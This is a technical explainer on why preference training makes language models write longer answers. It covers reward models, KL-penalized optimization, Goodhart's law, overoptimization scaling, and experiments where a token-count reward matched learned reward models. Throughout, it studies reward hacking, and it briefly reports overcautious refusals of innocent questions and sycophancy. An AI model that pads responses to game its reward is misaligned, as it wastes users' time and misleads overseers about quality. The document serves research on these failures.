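# Response length growth in preference training as drift the reward model was never tested on

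## How preference training works and what it means to validate a reward model

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward the responses that people judge better. Models tend to write longer answers afterward. Some of the added text is information that readers want, but some appears because the score that training maximizes rises with length, whether or not the extra words help.

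Verbosity is a mild fault, but length is easy to count, so it shows a more general problem unusually clearly. Optimization moves a model toward whatever raises its score, including kinds of response for which nobody has compared the score with human judgment. Understanding how this happens requires knowing where the score comes from and which tests it has passed.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

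A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x, and writes by sampling from that distribution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training updates one copy of the fine-tuned model, called the *policy*, and keeps another copy frozen as the *reference policy*, π_ref.

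Preference training next needs a set of comparisons, in which annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered 64,832 such judgments on summaries of Reddit posts. The judgments are noisy; their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Comparisons can also come from website votes or another language model.

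A *reward model* turns the comparisons into a score r(x, y) for any single response. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that each wins half the time. If one leads by a point, the model predicts that it wins 73% of the time. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. This is logistic regression on score differences. Any feature that helps tell winners from losers lowers the loss, whether it is accuracy, tone or word count.

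The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the result. For that reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

### Optimization under a KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, developers change the policy so that its responses score higher, while a penalty holds it near the reference policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which for one prompt reads

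$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy's, in units called nats. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each nat.

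The best possible policy has a closed form. Define Z(x) as the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and let

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting for r gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J(π) is largest when π = π\*. The optimal policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

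That exponential turns small differences in reward into large changes in odds. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their final policies. At that value, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the favored response by e², or about 7.4, even though the same lead means a nearly even 52.5% preference under Bradley–Terry. Real training runs move toward the optimum without reaching it.

Three algorithms recur in work on length:

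- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) draws responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and makes a response more probable if it scored above what a second network, the value function, predicted. It limits each update so that the new policy stays close to the one that wrote the responses.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimization) inverts the formula for the optimum, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and inserts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. The prompt term cancels, so the policy can learn straight from the preference pairs, with no separate reward model.
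- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, usually dividing by the group's standard deviation. This comparison takes the place of PPO's value function, and the update otherwise resembles PPO's.

### What held-out accuracy measures

Developers test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training. *Accuracy* is the share of those pairs that the model ranks as the annotators did. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracies of 61.5% on human-labeled answers to open-ended questions, 70% on technical answers ranked by votes, and 80% on synthetic dialogue. A rule that always picks the longer response gets 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% on the same sets. Public benchmarks use a harder test. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model must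 pick the one good response among four for each of 1,865 prompts. The best of the more than 100 models tested averaged 84.1%.

A reward model's accuracy is an average over a particular collection of response pairs. Its *validated range* is the kinds of response in that collection, where someone measured its agreement with human judgment. Preference training changes what the policy writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark accuracy may mislead once the policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's.

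Held-out accuracy can be badly misleading. Suppose that one kind of response makes up one in a million of the reference policy's outputs, and that the reward model mistakenly scores it 0.7 above everything else. A test set of 5,500 pairs drawn from the reference policy has roughly a 1% chance of containing even one example, so the mistake would almost certainly not affect the measured accuracy. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of that response by e^14, about 1.2 million, and produces it more than half the time. This policy's KL divergence from the reference is only about 7 nats, whereas the final summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues were 14 and 18 nats from theirs. Such a response may not exist for a given reward model, but a good held-out score does not rule it out.

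*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a real case, unrelated to length, in which policies trained with heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored the refusals highly, but a second reward model, not used in training, penalized them.

More broadly, benchmark scores don't reliably predict training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models at the time, a higher score on the first RewardBench was associated with worse policies after training. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), two reward models of different sizes did about equally well on preference tests, but the larger one had a notable advantage in reinforcement learning.

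Some of this mismatch has causes other than the policy leaving the validated range. Accuracy measures only which of two responses scores higher, not by how much. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. Malik and colleagues find that results can drop significantly when the reward model and the policy are trained from different base models. They also find that their benchmark correlates strongly with results when a system picks the best of several samples, and that it gives a helpful signal for PPO. Held-out accuracy is therefore evidence about responses like the tested ones, and that evidence weakens as the policy moves away from them.

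### Two ways for a length to be unvalidated

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer reads, "Ten minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." Another reads, "That's a great question, and the answer is simpler than many people think. To get a firm yolk, you will want to leave the egg in boiling water for ten minutes. Once those ten minutes have passed, cool the egg under the tap. In short: ten minutes in boiling water, then the tap." Both give the same advice, but the first takes 11 words and the second takes 53.

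Suppose a reward model's training and test pairs contain no answer longer than 30 words. The longer answer usually won in those pairs, and rightly, because "ten minutes" alone leaves out the cooling. The reward model learned to score longer answers higher, which was usually correct for that data. The 53-word answer is longer than any in the data, so its high score is an extrapolation.

A second reward model is trained on richer data, with answers of up to 100 words. The 50-word answers in this data explained what to change for a large egg or at high altitude, and annotators preferred them for it. The padded answer is an ordinary length for this data, and held-out accuracy may be high at every length. But no annotator compared two answers that differed in length and not in content, so the data cannot distinguish a preference for information from a preference for word count. A reward model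 that rewards word count passes the held-out test as well as one that rewards information.

The two gaps need different fixes. A histogram of lengths shows that long answers are missing, and collecting some fixes the first gap. The second gap doesn't show up in the histogram, and only pairs deliberately constructed to vary length while holding content fixed would help.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as a hypothetical example of two forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *extremal* Goodhart, length indicates quality in the training data but stops doing so somewhere outside it. In *causal* Goodhart, length and quality share a cause, such as informativeness, and selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

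### Early observations, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI teams working with GPT-3-generation models made the first careful records of length growth. These records are old now, but later experiments reuse the teams' methods and data.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the effect of length by keeping only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. Their policies still learned to write longer summaries. On news articles, which the policies had not trained on, the larger model's summaries averaged 127 characters after supervised fine-tuning and 175 after preference training. To separate length from quality, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted the human choice from which policy wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. When they set that logarithm to zero, as if the summaries were equally long, the preference for their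 policies over the human-written summaries fell by about 5%. The larger policy still won around 65% of the time, so length explained part of the gain but not most of it.

The same team came close to testing the second kind of gap. Labelers made small edits that improved existing summaries, and other labelers and the reward model then chose between the versions. Overall, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model favored the improved version 83.7% of the time, against 85.6% for humans, but this average hid a preference for length. When the edit lengthened the summary, the model favored the improved version 89.2% of the time and humans 88.6%. When it shortened the summary, the model did so 66.0% of the time and humans 76.2% (the paper's main text gives 62.6% and 76.4%). The model also did poorly on cruder padding, scoring a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time.

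Stiennon and colleagues also observed *over-optimization* when they optimized policies strongly against an earlier reward model. As optimization increased, human ratings of the summaries rose and then fell, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preference.

A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model to answer questions using a web browser. They used around 16,000 comparisons to train the reward model, kept 5,500 for evaluation only, and added a KL penalty to limit over-optimization. Choosing the highest-reward answer from 64 samples beat the supervised model in 68% of human comparisons, and PPO beat it in 58%. One explanation they offer is that most of the reward model's data came from supervised and best-of-n policies, which may have made it more robust to selection among samples than to PPO. *WebGPT* does not report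 length growth, but Singhal and colleagues later found large increases in length under PPO on its comparison data.

Gao and colleagues turned over-optimization into a measurement in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model played the human. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, from which the team trained smaller proxy reward models, and they then optimized policies against the proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under PPO followed

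$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

which rises, peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and then declines. The authors attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. Fresh comparisons from the current policy should help. If a and b stay constant, splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds b·d·log k to the final score. Because the judge was itself a reward model, a taste for length that it shared with the proxies would have gone unnoticed. A footnote nonetheless records that very long answers, where a short one would have been preferable, were "a real issue" in the team's other experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to DPO and its relatives, so doing without a separate reward model does not remove the effect.

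Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. Doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of additional policy movement. Their proof treats the true quality of each response as an independent random draw, with no shared features such as length. The result limits how far a policy can profitably move but does not predict the direction.

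## Why longer answers cost the policy so little

A KL budget limits how far a policy can move from the reference policy, but not in which direction. Training gains the most by moving in directions where reward rises fastest per nat of KL. Two small models show why length is often such a direction. They illustrate the arithmetic and leave out most of what happens in a real training run.

### Lengths that follow a bell curve

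Suppose that the reference policy's answers to a prompt have normally distributed lengths. Let z be the length of an answer in standard deviations above the mean. Suppose also that the reward depends on length alone and rises by g per standard deviation, so that g is the length slope. The optimal policy reweights each answer by e^(gz/β). Applying that factor to the bell curve and completing the square gives

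$$e^{-z^2/2}\,e^{gz/\beta} = e^{(g/\beta)^2/2}\;e^{-(z-g/\beta)^2/2}$$

The first factor on the right-hand side is a constant, so the result is the same bell curve shifted up by g/β standard deviations. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, so here it is (g/β)²/2 nats.

If the reference policy's answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 40, and g = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the optimal policy moves by 0.5/0.25 = 2 standard deviations, or 80 tokens, so its answers average 180. The shift is this large even though the preference for length is mild. Under Bradley–Terry, an answer one standard deviation longer than another wins 62% of the time. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 2 nats, a small fraction of the divergence reached by the summarization policies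 of Stiennon and colleagues. The average reward rises by 1, and the KL penalty subtracts 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

A comparison with best-of-n sampling shows how small 2 nats is. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that picking the highest-reward response out of n samples gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. For n = 19, this bound is 2.0 nats. The longest of 19 answers from the example's reference policy would average about 174 tokens, nearly as many as the optimal policy's 180.

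The KL divergence of 2 nats comes only from the change in length, because the reward does not distinguish between answers of the same length and so leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. About 2% of the reference policy's answers were longer than 180 tokens, compared with half of the new policy's.

Small increases in length also add very little KL divergence. Lengthening answers by d standard deviations raises reward by gd and KL divergence by d²/2 nats. In the example, the first tenth of a standard deviation adds 10 units of reward per nat, while the full increase averages 0.5 per nat. Even a strong KL penalty therefore permits some lengthening.

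The policy can gain reward with less divergence from the reference policy when the reward per standard deviation is higher. For length, that is the reward per token times the standard deviation of the reference policy's answer lengths. In the example, the reward is 0.0125 per token, and answers grow by 80 tokens when the standard deviation is 40 tokens. If it were 10, the same reward per token would lengthen answers by only 5 tokens. A standard deviation of 40 is realistic. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, drew ten answers to each of a set of grade-school math problems from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average, which for a bell curve implies a standard deviation of about 40.

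Drift in a feature depends on how much the feature varies, even when its distribution is not a bell curve. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models that agree with users' false beliefs, but its theorem covers any bounded feature of a response. For a fixed prompt and weak optimization, the drift in the feature is approximately its covariance with the reward under the reference policy, divided by β. A feature that never varies under that policy has zero covariance with any reward, so no reward can move it this way.

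In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the same bell-curve model, with several features, for constructions that they say are "not intended as empirical models of RLHF". They point out two properties of the optimum that matter when measuring a length slope. First, only differences between answers to the same prompt count, because adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged. If hard questions get long answers and high scores, the pooled data can show a steep slope even though longer answers to the same question don't score higher. Second, the scale of the reward matters. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings, and so the measured accuracy, unchanged, but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. In the example, it would lengthen answers by 160 tokens, with a KL divergence of 8 nats from the reference policy.

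### A slightly lower chance of stopping

At each step, a language model either writes another token or ends the response with an end-of-sequence token, so it does not draw a length from a bell curve. Suppose the reference policy stops with probability h = 1/100 at every step, so its answers average 100 tokens. A new policy stops with probability q = 1/200, so its answers average 200. When it continues, it chooses the next word with the same probabilities as the reference policy does when that policy continues.

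The KL divergence between two policies is a sum over tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states the decomposition as a lemma: take the divergence between the two next-token distributions at each step, average over the responses that the new policy writes, and add up the steps until the response ends. Each step's divergence splits further into a part for stopping or continuing and a part for the choice of word. The word part is zero here, because the two policies choose words alike. The stopping part is

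$$d = q\log\frac{q}{h} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-h} = 0.005\log 0.5 + 0.995\log\frac{0.995}{0.99} \approx 0.00155$$

The new policy reaches step t with probability (1 − q)^(t−1), so the total is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-q)^{t-1}\,d = \frac{d}{q} = 200\,d \approx 0.31 \text{ nats}$$

That is the KL divergence for the whole response, including its 100 additional tokens. The added text contributes nothing because it is what the reference policy would have written had it not stopped. More generally, multiplying the mean length by k produces a divergence of about k − 1 − log k nats, or 0.09 for answers 1.5 times as long and 0.90 for answers three times as long.

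Improving the content of answers can require a much larger KL divergence from the reference policy than lengthening them. Suppose that one in ten of the reference policy's answers mentions a certain useful fact. A policy that always mentions it must diverge from the reference by at least log 10, or 2.3 nats, which is more than seven times the divergence needed to double the length.

Increasing the mean length from 100 to 180 tokens adds 2 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy in the bell-curve example, but only 0.21 nats with a constant chance of stopping. The difference again comes from how much the reference policy's answer lengths vary. With a constant chance of stopping, their standard deviation is about as large as their mean, and 16% of the reference policy's answers already exceed 180 tokens.

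Human preference data contain both patterns. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue dataset average 79.6 tokens, with a standard deviation of 74.0 and a median of 57. If every token had the same chance of ending the response, that mean would give a median of about 55. Preferred Reddit summaries average 37.9 tokens, with a standard deviation of 13.9 and a median of 36, which is closer to a narrow bell curve. These figures pool many prompts, so they overstate how much the length of answers to any one prompt varies.

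Preference training lowered the chance of stopping in at least one measured case. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue about autism intervention, fed models a complete reference answer and recorded the probability of the end-of-sequence token at that point and as the models kept writing. The probability was consistently lower after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

### How a KL budget divides among features

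Length competes with other features that the reward favors, such as accuracy or a friendly tone. Suppose that there are several features, each independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, and that the reward rises by g_i per standard deviation of feature i. Moving each feature by d_i standard deviations earns Σ g_i d_i in reward and costs Σ d_i²/2 nats. For a budget of K nats, the best shifts are proportional to the slopes:

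$$d_i = g_i\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\sum_j g_j^2}}, \qquad \text{share of reward gained through feature } i = \frac{g_i d_i}{\sum_j g_j d_j} = \frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}$$

If the slopes are 0.5 for length, 0.4 for accuracy and 0.3 for tone, the best policy within a limit of 2 nats moves length by 1.41 standard deviations, accuracy by 1.13 and tone by 0.85. Length accounts for 50% of the reward gained and accuracy for only 32%, although their slopes are similar, because each feature's share is proportional to the square of its slope. All three features move at once, so answers can get longer and better at the same time.

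The total gain is √(2K) times the standard deviation of the reward. Mroueh shows that this is the most any policy can gain for K nats if the reward is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its extreme values are at least as rare as a bell curve's. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the optimal policy reaches this bound when the reward is normally distributed. They also show that, for any distribution, the optimal gain is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the bell-curve example, this gives the same gain, 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 1.

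The share of reward gained through length is r², where r is the correlation between length and reward among answers to one prompt (not the reward itself, which is written r(x, y)). The reward's variance is Σ g_j², so r = g_length/√(Σ g_j²). The share doesn't depend on β or K, so anyone can predict it before training from a few scored samples per prompt.

Singhal and colleagues took the necessary measurement for three reward models, using eight responses to each prompt. The table gives their correlations and the shares the model predicts.

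| Data | Within-prompt correlation r | Predicted share of reward gain, r² |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions (*WebGPT*) | 0.72 | 52% |
| Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | 0.55 | 30% |
| Synthetic dialogue | 0.67 | 45% |

The prediction is a low estimate of length's role, since the shares that Singhal and colleagues later measured under PPO were larger on all three datasets. It also assumes that features are independent. When they are correlated, rewarding one also changes the others, which matters once someone corrects the reward for length.

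Results from DPO fit the idea that length accounts for only part of a policy's KL divergence from the reference. Park and colleagues trained policies with several values of β, with and without a length penalty. Smaller values of β gave longer answers, as the models predict, but a policy's length correlated only weakly with its KL divergence. Some policies with the length penalty wrote answers no longer than those of a policy held much closer to the reference, yet they won more comparisons and had a higher KL divergence, and the extra divergence came from changes other than length.

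### One change that works on every prompt

The KL divergence does not measure how hard it is for gradient descent to get from one policy to another, which matters a great deal in real training. On summarization and safety tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the reward gained by trained policies with the theoretical limit. Picking the best of many samples came close to the limit, but PPO, GRPO and DPO gained substantially less reward than the limit allows at every KL divergence tested. The KL divergences calculated in the two small models are therefore lower bounds. If training ends well short of the optimum, the features a policy learns first can also account for a larger share of the gain than their slopes imply.

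Training can increase length more easily than it can improve content, because a single change to the stopping decision lengthens answers to every prompt, while improvements in content usually differ from prompt to prompt. Knowing how long to boil an egg does not help with a question about tax law. A simplified policy might have one adjustable number that lowers the chance of stopping everywhere and a separate number for the content of each answer. One pass over 10,000 prompts would update the shared number 10,000 times, mostly in the same direction, and each content number once. Real networks share much more between prompts, including general habits of accuracy, so the difference is smaller in practice.

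Merzouk and colleagues found something close to such a shared control inside a trained model. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict how many tokens of an answer remained. They then added the probe's direction to the activations at one layer of the Llama model while it solved math problems. This lengthened or shortened the answers depending on which way they pushed, and stronger pushes had larger effects. A probe trained on one dataset did not always work on others. Probes trained on one natural-language dataset beat a simple baseline in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets, while probes trained on counting exercises did so in only 2 of 28.

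Training can also produce a shared change without a reward. *The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) trained three models that write short image captions. For each caption a model generated, a training step lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token and did nothing else. The steps were very small and adjusted only the component that connects the image encoder to the language model. On three datasets not used in this training, captions became between two and nearly four times as long, with more relevant detail and more invented detail. On one of these datasets, GPT-4's coherence ratings, on a 1-to-5 scale, went from 3.12, 3.13 and 3.59 for the three original models to 2.87, 3.27 and 3.25. The experiment shows that lengthening is easy to learn and carries over to new images, but it does not compare how quickly models learn length and content.

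Length can also be easier to learn one stage earlier, when the reward model is trained. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero. Annotators had mostly preferred the longer response in the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, and overwhelmingly preferred the shorter one in the pairs it ranked confidently but incorrectly. Length was apparently among the few things the reward model learned easily, which would raise the slope g in later policy training.

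*Physics of RL* makes a related argument using a mathematical toy model of reinforcement learning across many training environments. In the model, a general strategy of reasoning about how to obtain reward competes with skills specific to each environment. Practicing the general strategy in one environment partly carries over to the others, so adding environments speeds up its learning, and it can come to dominate even if it was rare at the start. Writing more is general in the same sense, since practice on one prompt partly carries over to others. This is only an analogy, and the post warns against taking the details of its model too seriously.

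### Where the small models fail

A constant chance of stopping is least realistic at the natural end of an answer. After "Ten minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap", a good model almost always stops. If the reference policy stops there with probability 0.99, a policy that continues half the time adds 1.6 nats of KL divergence at that one decision, five times as much as doubling the length adds in the constant-chance model. The policy diverges less if it puts off the ending, with a compliment to the user at the start or an extra sentence of explanation in the middle, because the reference policy sometimes writes those too.

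Text past the natural end is also often bad. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva blocked the end-of-sequence token in the original captioning models during generation. This produces what the original model would write if it could not stop, which is the text that the stopping model assumes adds no KL divergence. These captions scored 2.05, 1.33 and 1.89 for coherence, compared with 2.87 to 3.27 for the trained models on the same dataset. The trained models must therefore have changed more than the stopping decision, and those changes add KL divergence that the calculation of 0.31 nats omits. Singhal and colleagues suspect that repetitive text has a high KL divergence from the reference policy. If so, the penalty would push a policy toward longer answers that are descriptive instead of repetitive.

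Real rewards also curve. Suppose the reward in the bell-curve example is 0.5z − 0.125z², which has the same slope at the mean but peaks two standard deviations above it. The optimal policy then moves by one standard deviation instead of two. Upward curvature can make a small average slope misleading. Shapira and colleagues point out that under strong optimization, rare responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average and even reverse the direction of drift.

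If the chance of stopping is constant, even a reward that rises linearly with length can outweigh the KL penalty. When each token earns c, each additional token multiplies an answer's probability under the optimal policy by 0.99, the reference policy's chance of continuing, times e^(c/β). Once this product reaches 1, longer answers are at least as likely as shorter ones, and no optimal policy exists. At β = 0.25 this happens at a reward of about 0.0025 per token, a fifth of the slope in the bell-curve example. The problem doesn't appear in that example because very long answers are so rare under a bell curve. It is worse for rewards with heavier tails, whose extreme values are more common still. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate errors in such rewards.

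In practice, a cap on response length stops the growth. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) describes a run in which the probability of stopping approached zero and almost every response eventually reached the cap. That run trained a model to imitate a teacher model, so a reward for length was not the cause, but it shows how far the probability of stopping can fall. A cap can also hide how strongly the reward favors length. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, answers to technical questions were already close to the limit before PPO, so they had little room to grow.

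## PPO on three datasets, and a reward that only measured length

The bell-curve model predicts how much of a policy's reward gain comes from length. Singhal and colleagues measured that share in a paper they first posted in October 2023 and revised in July 2024. They compared answers of similar length before and after PPO, then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on token count.

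### The training runs

All the main runs started from fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. Of the three datasets, WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer labeled as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies that a model wrote under contrasting prompts, one of which might ask for unhelpful outputs. Nobody judged these replies, and the label records which prompt produced which reply.

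The team trained a reward model on each dataset and ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps with a KL coefficient β of 0.04. They then sampled answers to 500 held-out prompts. Mean length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. In an appendix, the team also tried DPO, which lengthened answers to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

Caps on response length affect these figures. During PPO, the team cut answers off at 156 tokens on WebGPT and RLCD and at 256 on Stack. For the final measurements, the cap was 256 on all three datasets. The mean on Stack was 257, which implies that practically every answer reached the cap, and the team notes that this policy tended to write "unboundedly long outputs". Without the cap, the growth on Stack would have been more than 54 tokens.

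Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward. The team also trained a reward model on harmlessness judgments, and its rewards had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3. PPO against that model did not make answers longer, perhaps because a short refusal is usually harmless, although the outputs eventually "started to look strange" in other ways.

### Reward gains among answers of similar length

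To separate length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket. Their *non-length reward gain* (NRG) is the weighted average of those differences:

$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{\sum_{b'} n_{b'}}\,\big(\bar r_{\mathrm{PPO}}(b) - \bar r_{\mathrm{SFT}}(b)\big)$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bucket b from both policies combined, and SFT is the supervised fine-tuned model. If PPO only moved answers from short buckets to long ones, the NRG would be zero. Dividing the NRG by the total reward gain gives the share of the gain that length does not explain.

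The table compares that share with 1 − r², the bell-curve model's prediction, where r is the within-prompt correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues did not make this prediction.

| Dataset | Total reward gain | NRG | Non-length share | Same share at β = 0.12 | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% | 48% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% | 70% |
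| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% | 55% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks because a bucket yields a difference only if it contains answers from both policies. On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after standard PPO hardly overlapped, so the team repeated the analysis with a KL coefficient three times as large, which kept the two policies closer together. Length still explained 85% of the gain on WebGPT. In the plots of these runs, answers that were 40 tokens longer often gained more reward than PPO added at a fixed length.

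The buckets also mix prompts. An answer of 140 tokens is long for the supervised WebGPT model and short for the PPO policy, so the supervised answers in that bucket probably come from questions that call for detail, and the PPO answers from questions that don't. If the reward model scores the two groups of questions differently, that difference could raise or lower the NRG.

### Why length took more than predicted

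The bell-curve model ranks the datasets correctly but underestimates length on all of them. It also predicts that the shares do not depend on β. Tripling β changed them by 3 percentage points on Stack, 8 on RLCD, and 13 on WebGPT, where the overlap was poor.

Correlations between length and other features cannot by themselves account for the gap. Longer answers may contain more facts, which the reward model may score highly. But r already includes the effect of whatever varies with length, and bucketing by length attributes that same effect to length. If the features are jointly normal, the predicted share is 1 − r² whether or not they are independent.

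Averaging explains a little of the gap. The published r is a mean over prompts, and the mean of r² is larger than the square of the mean r. If r varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, length's predicted share on WebGPT would rise from 52% to 56%, far short of 98% or even 85%.

A likelier cause is that PPO learned to lengthen responses and little else. Lowering the chance of ending a response helps on every prompt, so a policy can learn it early. The team tried runs of up to 400 steps and generally saw no further improvement in reward, which suggests that training had stalled rather than ended too soon. Reward may also have risen more steeply, or more linearly, with length for long answers than for the short ones on which the team measured r. Lamparth and colleagues stress that a reward's reliance on a feature depends on the responses used to measure it, so that reliance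 can change as the policy changes.

On Stack, the cap limited how much reward the policy could gain from length. Without the cap, the non-length share would probably have fallen further below the predicted 70%. None of the experiments distinguishes between these explanations. Measuring the NRG throughout training would help, because if policies learn length first, length's share of the gain should start high and then decline.

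### A reward that counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues next ran PPO with no reward model. The reward for an answer y was

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

with the target length L set to 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 at the target and falls in a straight line on both sides. Any text of the right length gets full marks, whatever it says. The KL penalty stayed in place, except in one variant that dropped it. As a further baseline, the team drew eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest.

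They evaluated the models with the simulated judge from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for studying preference training without paying human annotators. The judge is a panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, that choose between two answers to the same prompt. The table gives mean lengths in tokens and win rates against the supervised model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
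| Standard PPO | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length-only PPO | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable on every dataset. By this test, three reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did no better than a reward that only measured length.

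The learned reward models look better when standard PPO is compared directly with length-only PPO. In the first version of the paper by Singhal and colleagues, length-only PPO won 48% of these comparisons on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD. The Stack result is about three standard errors below 50%. On Stack, then, the policy learned something besides length from the reward model that the judge valued, which is consistent with the dataset's high non-length share. The comparison with the supervised model did not show this.

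Model judges do rate longer answers somewhat higher, but that doesn't fully explain the WebGPT results. The length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and almost tied with those from standard PPO, which averaged 230. They also did better against the supervised model than the longest of eight answers did, even though those averaged 141 tokens, so training on length must have changed something besides length.

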